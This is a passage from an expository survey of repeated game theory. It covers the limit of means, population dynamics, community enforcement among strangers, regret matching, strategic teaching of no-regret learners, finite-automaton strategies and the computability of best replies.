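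Sakahara and Sato conclude that the limit of means treats a one-shot game as "repeated an enormous number of times, day after day". In the battle of the sexes, they replace the mixed equilibrium with two fixed cycles. Player 1 goes to the concert twice and then to the film once, while player 2 goes to the concert three times and then to the film six times. Over nine evenings, the four combinations of choices occur 2, 4, 1 and 2 times, the same proportions as under independent mixing. But fixed cycles are predictable, so the equilibrium depends on the assumption that neither player knows about them. A player 2 who noticed player 1's cycle could match player 1's choice every evening and average 4/3 instead of 2/3.

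### Which model fits a very long game?

The table compares the models for two players in the prisoner's dilemma who observe each other's actions.

| Model | Known last day? | Does a single point count? | Can they cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finite game, small gains ignored | Yes | No | Yes, for most of the game |
| Limit of means | No | No | Yes |
| Overtaking | No | Yes | Yes |
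| Discounting, δ at least ¼ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Huge game, limit of means | Yes | No | Yes |
| Huge game, overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |

Cooperation is impossible only when the players know which day is the last and care about every point. A game with an enormous number of days can therefore resemble either an infinite game or a game played once, depending on what the players know about its end and which losses they ignore.

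Rival firms or neighbours usually don't know when they will stop dealing with each other, and they care at least a little about today, so discounting with a high δ fits them best, preferably with a plan that doesn't require them to know δ exactly. The limit of means is a convenient way to find which payoffs they can reach, provided that those payoffs are strictly above the minmax values and no two players have equivalent payoffs. It is a poor guide to what they will do on a particular day or how much a punisher will put up with.

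When the players know which day is the last, as laboratory subjects often do, a finite game in which they ignore small gains fits better. Rubinstein argued in 1991 that people may perceive even a short game of fixed length as endless. Benoît and Krishna object that an infinite game gives little reason to expect the changes in behaviour that experimenters typically see near the end. Dresher and Flood's pair of players, for example, stopped cooperating with two plays to go. The same objection applies to the huge game, where any finite number of final days is negligible.

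## Anonymous populations and learning: attempts to remove the effect of memory

The case for the stage equilibrium requires that players learn from the past but that their choices today do not change what others do later. Game theorists have tried to build repeated games that meet both conditions, either by pairing each player with a stranger every day or by having players follow simple learning rules instead of plans to reward and punish.

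### Populations that adjust

In his mass-action argument, Nash assumed that the frequencies of actions were stable. At the 1994 Nobel seminar, Weibull replaced that assumption with a process of adjustment in which each member of a very large population reconsiders their action at random times. By the law of large numbers, the individual switches add up to a smooth change in the share of the population choosing each action, which differential equations can describe.

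The result depends on how people choose a new action. Suppose they tend to switch towards some action that earns more than their population's average, even if nobody uses it yet. Then if the shares of people using each action stop changing, those shares must form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some action would earn more than the average and attract people. Nobody needs to know the payoffs in the other positions.

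This fails if people only copy actions already in use. In a population where everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no defector to copy, so cooperation lasts forever. Weibull proves three weaker results for imitation that favours actions with above-average payoffs. A resting point is a Nash equilibrium if every action is in use there, if it is stable against small disturbances, or if the shares of people using each action approached it from a start at which every action was in use.

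The best-known process of this kind is the replicator dynamics, which biologists use. An action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the share c of cooperators changes at the rate −c(1 − c). If 1 per cent of people defect at first, 99 per cent do after about 9.2 units of time.

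But the shares may never settle. In matching pennies, let p and q be the shares of row and column players who show heads. Under the replicator dynamics, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes, so unless both shares start at one half, they circle that point forever, though their averages over a full circuit equal one half.

Even when shares settle, they may do so only temporarily. At the same Nobel seminar, Selten described a theorem he had proved with Peter Hammerstein about a standard genetic model in which two genes shape behaviour. In the model, only a Nash equilibrium can withstand every new mutation, but a population can rest elsewhere until a mutation appears that can dislodge it. They compared such a population to a streetcar that waits at several stops before it reaches the terminus. Anyone observing the population during one of these temporary rests would see steady play that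 is not an equilibrium.

The smooth equations are also only an approximation. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) ask how well they describe large but finite populations in which individuals adjust at random. Over a fixed period the fit improves as the population grows, but the limit of means depends on play after any such period. A finite group of pure imitators can lose an action by chance, after which no one can copy it.

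### Equilibria that need an infinite population

Finite populations cause another difficulty if people from the same group play each other. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, point out that nobody can play against themselves, so the mix of opponents each person faces differs slightly from the mix in the whole population.

The stag hunt has a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter chases the deer with probability one half. Suppose that 50 of 100 hunters always chase the deer and 50 always take hares. A deer hunter has 99 possible partners, of whom 49 chase the deer, and so expects a payoff of 2 × 49/99, or about 0.99, but would get 1 by taking a hare. A hare hunter gets 1 but has 50 deer hunters among the possible partners, and so would expect about 1.01 by switching. Every hunter would therefore gain by switching, and the same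 is true of any even number of hunters split evenly. The mixed equilibrium has a counterpart only in an infinite population.

In the battle of the sexes, the distortion has the opposite effect. People get nothing when they meet someone with the same habit, and each person has slightly fewer of their own kind to meet, so everyone strictly prefers to keep their habit. Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that a symmetric equilibrium that uses every action has a counterpart in finite populations exactly when each action is a worst reply to itself. In games with two actions, these equilibria are also the ones that can resist a small invasion by people who behave differently. This equivalence can fail with three actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix resists invasion but has no counterpart in finite populations when a tie gives a higher payoff than a loss.

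Nash's version largely avoids the problem because each position has its own population, so a row player's choice does not change the mix of column players.

### Contagion among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that retaliation can reach a player even in a large population, which was supposed to prevent it because two people who meet today will hardly ever meet again. Suppose that everyone in a town pairs off at random each day to play the prisoner's dilemma. They see what happens in their own match, but never learn who their partner was or what happened in other matches. Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) takes from Kandori a strategy in which each person cooperates until one of their matches ends in anything but mutual cooperation, and defects forever after that.

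In a town of 10,000, a single defection leaves two people defecting the next day, then about four, then about eight. A person keeps cooperating only if that day's partner cooperates, so the share of cooperators is roughly squared every day. More than half the town defects after 13 days, and nearly everyone after 17. By then the first defector has about a one in 600 chance of having met the original victim again.

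Under the limit of means, defecting therefore lowers a player's average from 4 to 1, whatever the size of the town, because the days before the contagion returns do not affect the long-run average. Discounting makes little difference, since with Aumann's payoffs a discount factor of about 0.9 is enough to deter permanent defection in this town. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that the patience required rises only with the logarithm of the population, because the number of defectors grows exponentially at first.

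It is harder to see why anyone would spread the contagion. Someone who meets a defector on the first day knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and a patient person might go on cooperating to slow the collapse. Kandori solves this by making the payoff from cooperating with a defector very low, but it has to become implausibly low as the population grows. The problem disappears under the limit of means, but only because the first defector keeps infecting others, so everyone's average falls to 1 whether or not a particular victim spreads the contagion.

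Glenn Ellison found a better solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). He softened the punishment by having everyone observe a random number each day and forgive all past defections if the number is high enough. The chance of forgiveness is set so that a player who has seen only cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and starting to defect. A player who has met a defector then prefers to defect, because one more defector does less damage when defection is already spreading.

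Ellison also showed how to do without the random number. Suppose that a discount factor of about 0.9 gives the right incentives and that the true factor is 0.999. The players can treat their days as 105 separate games, the first played on days 1, 106, 211 and so on, the second on days 2, 107, 212 and so on. A defection in one game has no effect on the others. Each game is played once every 105 days, and 0.999 to the power of 105 is about 0.9, so these very patient players behave within each game as if they were less patient.

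Contagion works well in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the best reply to anything. It works less well when sellers choose between good and bad products and buyers want only good ones. A buyer who receives a bad product from a stranger on day 1 will probably meet an honest seller on day 2, so has no reason to stop buying. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this by delaying the punishment. Nobody reacts during a long opening phase, so a buyer who has been cheated can later infer that many others have been too, and that refusing to buy is now sensible. Wolitzky reports a more general theorem, by Joyee Deb, Takuo Sugaya and himself, that extends the folk theorem to anonymous random matching. Anonymity alone therefore does not restore the stage equilibrium.

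### When strangers do treat each day separately

Wolitzky suspects that these results are too optimistic, and finds that a small change to the model reverses them. Suppose each person in the town has an independent 1 per cent chance of being someone who always defects. There will be about 100 such people, give or take 10. If an ordinary person also decides to defect every day, the town looks just as it would with, say, 101 habitual defectors instead of 100.

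These two numbers are almost equally likely to occur by chance, so the future cannot depend much on which one occurs. An ordinary person who always defects therefore loses almost nothing later and gains a point on every day when they would have cooperated. So in a large enough population, people defect almost all the time in every Nash equilibrium, at every discount factor.

If people recognise their partners, pairs can cooperate on their own by using trigger strategies against each other, provided that they expect to meet again soon enough. In a population of size N with discount factor δ, this cooperation collapses when (1 − δ)N is large. In the town of 10,000, (1 − δ)N is 10 when δ is 0.999 but only 0.01 when δ is 0.999999, so at the higher discount factor two people can cooperate even though they rarely meet. The limit of means corresponds to letting δ go to 1 with N fixed, so it favours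 cooperation between pairs in a town of any size.

Information about partners can also sustain cooperation among strangers. In Kandori's paper, patient strangers can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with their behaviour. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, find cooperation even with some players committed to fixed strategies, when people see a few of their partner's past actions. Gossip can also be enough if partners can talk before they play, because news of a cheat spreads through a town about as fast as contagion does but harms only the cheat.

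In the opposite case, a crowd observes only a noisy total, such as a market price or the pollution in a lake. Suppose the total carries at most K bits of information a day and each person's contribution is subject to some independent error. Wolitzky and Sugaya prove that when (1 − δ)N/K is large enough, the average person gains almost nothing by changing what they do on a single day. The table sets out the main cases.

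| What people observe | Population and patience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every action in the population | Any size, δ high enough | Cooperation possible |
| Their own matches, without names | Fixed size, δ close to 1 | Cooperation possible |
| The same, with some habitual defectors | Very large, any δ | Almost constant defection |
| Their own matches, with names and some habitual defectors | (1 − δ)N large | Almost constant defection |
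| The same, with few enough habitual defectors | (1 − δ)N small | Cooperation between pairs possible |
| A noisy total | (1 − δ)N/K large | Nearly the best choice each day |

The theorem in the last row gives the condition for an approximate correlated equilibrium of the stage game, averaged over the population, which is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. The condition compares each action with the alternatives, given what the others tend to do when a person takes that action. In the prisoner's dilemma the distinction makes no difference, because constant defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

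Kalai and Shmaya (2013), in *Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, study how many players a repeated game needs before they can safely ignore the future. Their players see a noisy public outcome each day, ignore their own effect on it and choose what is best for that day. This is approximately an equilibrium if the number of players grows faster than the square of the number of days. By this measure, a game of 100 days needs well over 10,000 players and a game of 10,000 days needs well over 100 million, while no finite number is enough for a game that never ends.

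### One player who stays and many who leave

Another way to remove retaliation is to let every opponent leave after one day. This leads to constant defection in the usual prisoner's dilemma, as in the textbook exercise about a long-lived player and a series of newcomers.

Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, show that this does not always lead to the stage equilibrium. For example, if each newcomer moves first and the long-lived player responds, both can cooperate, because the newcomer fears immediate punishment and the long-lived player wants later newcomers to cooperate too. Their analysis assumes that newcomers know the history, so the long-lived player can still influence what future opponents expect.

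In one of their games the long-lived player chooses the row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The best stage equilibrium gives the long-lived player 4/3. If newcomers expected Up and Down with equal probability, however, Left would be one of their best replies, and the long-lived player would average 3. With discounting this is out of reach when newcomers see only past actions. The long-lived player must sometimes choose Down, which pays at most 2 that day. Let v be the highest equilibrium payoff. Since play after Down can be worth at most v, and the player must be willing to choose Down at the start of the best equilibrium,

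v ≤ (1 − δ) × 2 + δv,

which gives v ≤ 2 for every δ below 1. (If no equilibrium reaches v exactly, the same argument works for equilibria close to it.)

Under the long-run average, 3 is an equilibrium payoff. Newcomers can compare the player's past total with a target and respond less favourably when the player is ahead and more favourably when behind. By a version of the strong law of large numbers, these corrections offset any advantage from choosing Up too often. The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore jumps when discounting disappears. Using the long-run average again moves play further from the stage equilibrium, this time against opponents who care only about today.

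### Regret

The second approach keeps the same players but restricts how they use the past. Instead of planning rewards and punishments, each looks back and asks whether another action would have done better. Let s(t) be the profile played on day t and s₋ᵢ(t) the other players' part of it. Player i's regret for action a after T days is

R_T(a) = [sum over days t up to T of (uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(s(t)))] / T.

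Take ten days of matching pennies, with player 1 trying to match:

| Player 1 showed | Player 2 showed heads | Player 2 showed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 days | 2 days |
| Tails | 4 days | 2 days |

Player 1 won on four days and lost on six, for an average of −0.2. Showing heads every day would have won six times and averaged 0.2, so the regret for heads is 0.4. Showing tails every day would have averaged −0.2, so the regret for tails is 0.

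Conditional regret is a finer measure that considers replacing an action only on the days the player took it. On the six days when player 1 showed tails, the total payoff was −2, and heads would have made it 2. Dividing the difference of 4 by all ten days again gives a regret of 0.4, this time for not having replaced tails with heads. The two measures always agree when there are only two actions, but with three or more, a player can have no regret for any single action and still wish they had replaced one action with another.

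Regret is calculated with the other players' past actions held fixed. Two players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma each have a regret of 1 for not defecting, even if both are using the trigger strategy. Like the argument from steady play, an argument based on regret assumes that a player's own choices have no effect on the others. But it does not require the others to be stationary, because a player can keep regret small against any sequence of actions.

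### Blackwell's theorem and regret matching

This can be proved with a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956, about games in which each day's payoff is a list of numbers. A player wants the average list to approach a closed, convex target set, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the current average x is outside the set, and y is the point of the set nearest to x. Blackwell's condition concerns the line through y at right angles to the segment from x to y (a plane or its equivalent if the list has more than two numbers). For every such x, the player must have a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff list off x's side of this line, whatever the opponent chooses. If the condition holds, the player can make the distance between the average and the set shrink to zero with probability one.

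The proof follows the squared distance. Let D_T be the distance after T days. Since the expected payoff list never points further away from the set, only the random part of the day's payoff can add to the distance, and this gives

expected value of (T + 1)² × D²_{T+1} ≤ T² × D²_T + C

for some constant C. Over T days the right-hand side grows at most in proportion to T, so D_T is typically no more than about √(C/T).

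For regret, the list contains the player's regret for each action, and the target is the set of lists with no positive number. Let R⁺(a) be the regret for a if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In regret matching, the player chooses each action with probability p(a) proportional to R⁺(a). Then, for every action b of the opponent,

sum over a of R⁺(a) × [u(a, b) − u(p, b)] = 0,

because u(p, b) is itself the average of the u(a, b) with the same weights. Expected new regret therefore falls exactly on Blackwell's line. In matching pennies, the typical positive regret is at most 2/√T, or 0.02 after 10,000 days, even if the opponent knows the rule and tries to defeat it.

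Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell extended the idea to conditional regret in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). In their procedure, a player usually repeats yesterday's action a. The probability of switching to b is the positive conditional regret for not having replaced a with b, divided by a large constant. If the constant is 4 in the ten-day example, player 1 switches to heads with probability 0.1 after playing tails and repeats heads after playing heads.

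They proved that if every player follows this procedure, the long-run frequencies of action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The link between regret and equilibrium is an identity. If f(s) is the share of days on which the players chose profile s, player i's conditional regret for not having replaced a with b is

sum over profiles s with sᵢ = a of f(s) × [uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)].

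Suppose a device draws a profile with probabilities f(s) and recommends to each player their action in it. Player i would gain this same amount by choosing b whenever the device recommends a. If no such gain is positive, f is a correlated equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each day of cooperation adds 1 to a player's total regret for not defecting, so players whose average regret vanishes must defect on almost every day. Learning from averages therefore leads to the stage equilibrium in this game, even though the players remember everything. The result is weaker in other games. In Osborne's game with payoffs of 6, 7, 2 and 0, a device can coordinate the players so that each gets an average payoff of 5 and nobody has regret, but this arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium. Learning players can correlate their choices without a device, because they all respond to the same history. The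 frequencies of their choices also need not settle on one point in the set of no-regret arrangements.

### What average play reaches

In a two-player zero-sum game, average play approaches equilibrium if both players' regret vanishes. Let v be the value of the game, and suppose that each player's regret is at most ε. Some action gives player 1 at least v against player 2's past frequencies, so player 1 has averaged at least v − ε. Similarly, player 1 has averaged at most v + ε. Player 1 can therefore get at most v + 2ε against player 2's frequencies, so those frequencies are nearly optimal. By the same argument, player 1's frequencies are also nearly optimal.

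The averages can approach an equilibrium while the players' choices do not, as the circling populations in matching pennies illustrate. Yang Cai, Gabriele Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games*, found that mixed strategies under popular variants of regret matching can keep moving even in a zero-sum game with three actions per player. They proved that the strategies do settle under some smoothed variants. Whether strategies settle may not matter for a claim about long-run frequencies, but it matters for predicting play on a given day.

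Outside zero-sum games, learning rules face a more basic obstacle to reaching Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. In 2003 they proved that no uncoupled system of smooth adjustment equations leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. A small game shows why the missing information matters when each player's rule depends only on yesterday's profile and that player's own payoffs.

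| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium in pure strategies is (C, C). Suppose the rules always lead to a pure equilibrium when a game has one. Then a player who made a best reply yesterday must repeat that action today, because the other player's payoffs might make yesterday's profile the only pure equilibrium, in which case both must stay there, and an uncoupled rule does not depend on the other player's payoffs.

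If play starts anywhere but (C, C), the players never reach that equilibrium. When player 1 is at C and player 2 is not, player 2 is making a best reply, since all three actions give the same payoff against C, and so does not move to C. The same holds with the players reversed. When neither is at C, one of them is making a best reply and does not move, so they cannot both move to C at once.

Rules with a longer memory can succeed. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that remembering two days is enough to reach pure equilibria, but the players get there by trying actions at random until everyone happens to be satisfied. Other random search methods can bring play close to mixed equilibria most of the time. These results show that players can reach equilibrium without knowing anyone else's payoffs, but blind search through all combinations of the players' actions can take very long and poorly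 describes how people improve with experience.

### Learning about strategies

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer instead assume that players begin with beliefs about the others' entire strategies in the repeated game, including how the others will react. Each player discounts future payoffs, makes a best reply to these beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule. If the beliefs do not rule out anything that can actually happen, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

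Play converges to an equilibrium, but a different one from that in the original argument. Suppose each prisoner thinks that the other either uses the trigger strategy or always defects, and considers the trigger strategy likely enough to make cooperation worth trying. If both do use the trigger strategy, each soon becomes confident of this and they cooperate forever. Under regret matching, the same two prisoners would have ended up defecting because, unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, they would not have taken each other's reactions into account.

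The condition on beliefs is also demanding. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many games, when players consider a wide and varied set of opponent strategies possible, their own best replies fall outside the set the other player considered. Players can correct mistaken beliefs through experience only if their initial beliefs allowed for something close enough to the truth.

### Teaching a learner

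Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager criticised the whole enterprise of learning one-shot equilibria by repeated play in *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007). In a repeated game, they argued, a player who learns also teaches, since the other side is learning from what the player does. One of their examples is this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
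| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

On any given day, Bottom is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and the only equilibrium of the stage game is Bottom and Left, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. But if player 1 chooses Top every day, a player 2 who learns from past frequencies will switch to Right, and player 1 will then get 3.

Player 1 can do better still by choosing Top at random slightly more than a third of the time, because Right is player 2's better reply whenever Top's frequency is above one third. Player 1 then averages almost 3⅔, while player 2 averages about ⅔, less than in the stage equilibrium. In the long run player 2 has no regret, and player 1 has a permanent regret of about ⅓ for not always choosing Bottom. But acting on that regret would lower player 1's average to 2. A player who wants the highest long-run average therefore has no general reason to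 follow a rule that removes regret.

Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan measured the advantage in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (2019). Under mild conditions, a player who faces a learner without regret can average at least as much as by announcing a mixed strategy in advance and letting the learner reply to it (3⅔ in the example). Against some learners with three or more actions, the player can do better still by changing behaviour over time, but this extra gain is not available against learners who also remove conditional regret. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues extended that protection to a wider class of games, including ones in which players move several times. A protected learner still replies to whatever strategy the other player commits to, so the other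 player can still teach it.

A defender of learning models can reply that the models were meant for large populations, where nobody can teach. If 10,000 people play in player 1's position and one of them switches to Top, that person loses a point a day and changes the frequency of Top by only one ten-thousandth. This answers the two-player example well, but it does not cover a large firm that faces many small customers, because the firm can teach the customers even though they cannot teach the firm.

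Even when each person is a small part of a population, removing the effect of memory requires some noise in the other population's reply. Suppose that 3,334 of the 10,000 choose Top, and that the people in player 2's position see the exact frequency each day and reply to it the next. They choose Right, because 0.3334 is above one third. Each person who chooses Top gets 3. Anyone who switched to Bottom would get 4 for one day, but the frequency would fall to 0.3333, everyone in the other population would move to Left, and the person who switched would get 2 a day from then on. All 10,000 therefore have reason to continue, although about a third of them choose Top, which is the worse action every day. If people saw the frequency only roughly, one person's switch would hardly change the chance that the other population moves to Left, and someone who was not extremely patient would do better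 to choose Bottom.

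## Can players with limited computation carry out these strategies?

After 20 days, the prisoner's dilemma has more than a trillion possible histories. Nobody could memorize an action for each, so players need a rule short enough to remember. They also have to find the rule, which may be harder than following it. These limits would strengthen the argument for the stage equilibrium if they left players unable to threaten each other, but would weaken it if players could find threats and schedules more easily than the stage equilibrium.

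### Strategies as machines

In Rubinstein's (1986) *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player chooses a finite automaton, or machine. A machine has finitely many states, one of which is the starting state. Each state specifies today's action, and a transition rule determines tomorrow's state from today's state and the other player's action.

Restricting players to machines changes little by itself. A machine can store any repeating schedule and a permanent punishment, so players in the prisoner's dilemma can still reach every individually rational payoff pair that such a schedule produces.

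A limit on the size of machines matters more when the players know which day is the last. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma lasts T days and each machine must have fewer than T states. Against the trigger strategy for cooperation, a player can gain only by cooperating for T − 1 days and defecting on the last. This takes T states, because a machine that faces cooperation every day and returns to an earlier state will repeat its earlier actions. So cooperating to the end is an equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves a more general result for two players whose machines have at least as many states as the game has days. As the game grows longer, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set of all feasible, individually rational payoffs, provided that the limit on one machine's size grows more slowly than exponentially. Limited memory therefore weakens the case for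 the stage equilibrium, since a known last day was one of the few conditions that forced players with memories to defect.

### Threats that nobody uses

Rubinstein also assumes that players prefer simplicity. They compare long-run averages first and, if these are equal, prefer the machine with fewer states. He interprets this as a tiny penalty for keeping each state, even if the player never uses it.

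Trigger strategies are then no longer in equilibrium. If both players cooperate forever, neither enters the punishing state, so each would rather drop it and cooperate unconditionally. But if one player does so, the other gains by defecting. Rubinstein compares this to social institutions and human abilities that degenerate when people do not use them regularly.

A player can have reason to keep a threat if ordinary play uses the same state of the player's machine. Suppose two players take turns defecting alone, each using a machine with two states. In the first state, the player defects until the other cooperates, then moves to the second. In the second, the player cooperates for one day and returns to the first. If they start in different states, each averages 2½ a day. A player who defects out of turn gets 1 instead of 0 that day, but the other keeps defecting until the player cooperates.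 Neither player can do as well with one state, because against the other's machine, always defecting averages 1 and always cooperating averages 2.

Rubinstein requires each machine to remain optimal on every day of actual play, not only at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only constant defection and play that settles into a cycle in which exactly one player defects each day and each player averages more than 1. With Aumann's payoffs, the two averages in such a cycle add up to 5.

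The proof first shows that both players must change their actions on the same days. If player 1 changed action from one day to the next and player 2 did not, player 2 could use a single state for both days and leave it upon seeing player 1's change. The cycle therefore contains either only days when exactly one player defects or only days when both cooperate or both defect.

If the cycle includes joint cooperation, a player who defects on such a day sends the other's machine to a different point in the cycle, because the machine has no spare states for punishment. Defecting is unprofitable only if the stretch of days skipped has a higher average payoff than the whole cycle. Ending that stretch at its last day of joint cooperation can only raise its average, and we can then repeat the argument from that day. The stretches eventually return to a day already used, having gone around the cycle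 a whole number of times. Their combined average must then equal the cycle's average, which is impossible if each stretch has a higher one.

### Punishing once at the start

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, require machines to be optimal only at the start of the game. This makes cooperation possible again, because players can use their punishments once before they settle into cooperation.

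For example, suppose both players start in a defecting state, switch to a cooperating state once the other defects, and switch back if the other defects again. Both defect on day 1 and cooperate every day after that. A player who later defects gets 5, then 1 on a day of joint defection before cooperation resumes. Repeating this averages 3, less than the 4 from cooperation. A one-state machine can't average 4 either, since always defecting averages 3 and always cooperating averages 0. From day 2 each player would like to drop the defecting state, so Rubinstein's stricter requirement excludes this pair.

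Rubinstein and Abreu prove that in symmetric games with two actions each, all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, this shrinks the quadrilateral of equilibrium payoffs to two lines, one from (1, 1) to (4, 4) and the other from (4, 1) to (1, 4). The lopsided schedule that pays 4.7 and 1.2 is no longer an equilibrium, because it combines joint cooperation with lone defection. A preference for simpler strategies narrows the set of equilibria considerably, but it does not single out the stage equilibrium, which pays (1, 1), because other points on the two lines remain.

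Even this narrowing depends on the details. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, point out that Rubinstein and Abreu's players would accept a vastly larger machine to gain one cent, and that they never choose a machine at random. Hernández and Solan instead charge a small amount for each state and allow random choices. As the charge shrinks to zero, nearly the whole range of payoffs returns. (They measure minmax values with pure punishments and assume that the payoffs above them fill an area.)

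In these equilibria, the players first punish each other, then follow a long fixed sequence, and finally settle into the agreed cycle by reusing some states from that sequence. A machine in a reused state accepts either of two actions. The other player could exploit this if they knew which states were reused, but finding out would require too large a machine.

### Simple forecasts

Players may also want their beliefs about each other to be simple. Eliaz (2003), in *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts*, tests the idea that players in a steady state forecast each other's strategies correctly. He asks which equilibria survive if a player replaces the correct forecast with a simpler one whenever the simpler one still leads to a best reply. A simpler forecast has fewer changes of state, fewer reactions to the forecasting player's actions, or both.

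One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. An intelligence officer finds that the enemy will cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. The officer could give the simpler but false report that the enemy always defects. This would still lead to the right action, because cooperating is the best reply to constant defection and, if the future matters enough, to the enemy's real strategy as well.

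With discounted payoffs, Eliaz proves that only sequences of pure stage equilibria survive in chicken, with one player defecting and the other cooperating each day. The argument from steady play was meant to establish this conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, constant cooperation and constant defection both survive. Any forecast simpler than the trigger strategy describes a partner who never reacts, and the best reply to such a partner is to defect. A player therefore needs to keep the threat in mind to see why cooperating is better. Eliaz presents his results as a criticism of the correct-forecast interpretation, since so few equilibria fit it once players have even a slight preference for simpler forecasts.

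### Best replies that no program can find

Even if players can use any strategy that a computer program can carry out, with no limit on time or memory, a player who knows the other's program may be unable to find a best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen identify the two-player games in which this can happen under the limit of means. If player 1 has at least two actions and some outcome pays player 1 more than the minmax value in pure actions, player 2 can use a program to which a best reply exists, but no program can carry one out. If no outcome pays more than that value, this cannot happen, because player 1 can calculate player 2's next action and get the highest payoff every day. Vicki Knoblauch had already proved the result for the prisoner's dilemma in 1994.

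The strategy's play encodes a problem that no program can solve. Suppose we number all computer programs and run each one with its own number as input. Let A be the numbers of the programs that stop with output 0, and B the numbers of those that stop with any other output. The remaining programs run forever. No program that always answers 0 or 1 can answer 1 for every number in A and 0 for every number in B. Suppose program k did. If it answered 0 for its own number, k would be in A, where the correct answer is 1, and if it answered 1, k would be in B, where the correct answer is 0.

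In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can turn this into a series of tests on days 2, 4, 8 and so on. On day 2ᵗ, player 1 must cooperate if t is in A, must defect if t is in B, and may do either if program t never stops. Player 2 cannot always check player 1's move immediately, but runs the programs a little longer each day and eventually discovers any mistake. Player 2 cooperates every day until discovering a mistake, then defects forever.

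Player 1's best reply is to give the right answer on every test day and defect on all other days, which gives an average payoff of 5. But any program player 1 uses must give a wrong answer on some test, since otherwise it would separate A from B. Player 2 eventually finds the mistake, and player 1's average falls to at most 1. Tossing a coin to choose answers does not help, because with probability one some guess is wrong.

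These strategies are not an equilibrium, because player 2 averages 0. To get an equilibrium of this kind, Dargaj and Simonsen need the stronger condition that some equilibrium of the repeated game gives player 1 more than the minmax value. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. Both players can cooperate on ordinary days, punish any departure from cooperation on those days, and use the rare test days as before, so each averages 4.

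The condition fails in deadlock, where both players prefer joint defection to joint cooperation. Suppose each player gets 1 from joint cooperation and 2 from joint defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player's minmax value is 2 and their payoffs never total more than 4, so neither can average more than 2 in equilibrium.

The same condition is enough for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In that equilibrium, if player 2 discovers a mistake on day T, the punishment lasts until day T² instead of forever.

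Two computers could not play the equilibrium with tests, but they could get the same payoffs with ordinary trigger strategies. Here the result only reduces the set of equilibria that players can carry out. It is a more serious problem for the assumption that players who know each other's strategies will make best replies. The argument from steady play avoids this problem, because a player facing a stationary opponent only has to compare a few actions.

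The gap between 5 and 1 is also due in large part to the limit of means. A program with a list of the first 30 correct answers passes every test for more than two billion days. With discounting, a program with a long enough list gets a player as close as desired to the best possible payoff, so a player who ignores small gains can still use a program.

### Finding an equilibrium with two players

Players who can't always find a best reply might still look for strategies that form an equilibrium, but this appears to be difficult in a single play. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game with many actions is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, which includes discrete versions of finding the fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Computer scientists generally think that no algorithm solves these problems efficiently, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power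 of the problem's size.

Finding an equilibrium is easier in the repeated game. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an efficient method for two players who care about average payoffs. In the outline given by *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013), the method first finds each player's minmax value and the mixed strategy that punishes them. This means solving two-player zero-sum games, which linear programming does efficiently. The method then looks for a combination of outcomes that gives both players at least their minmax values, and the players use it as their schedule.

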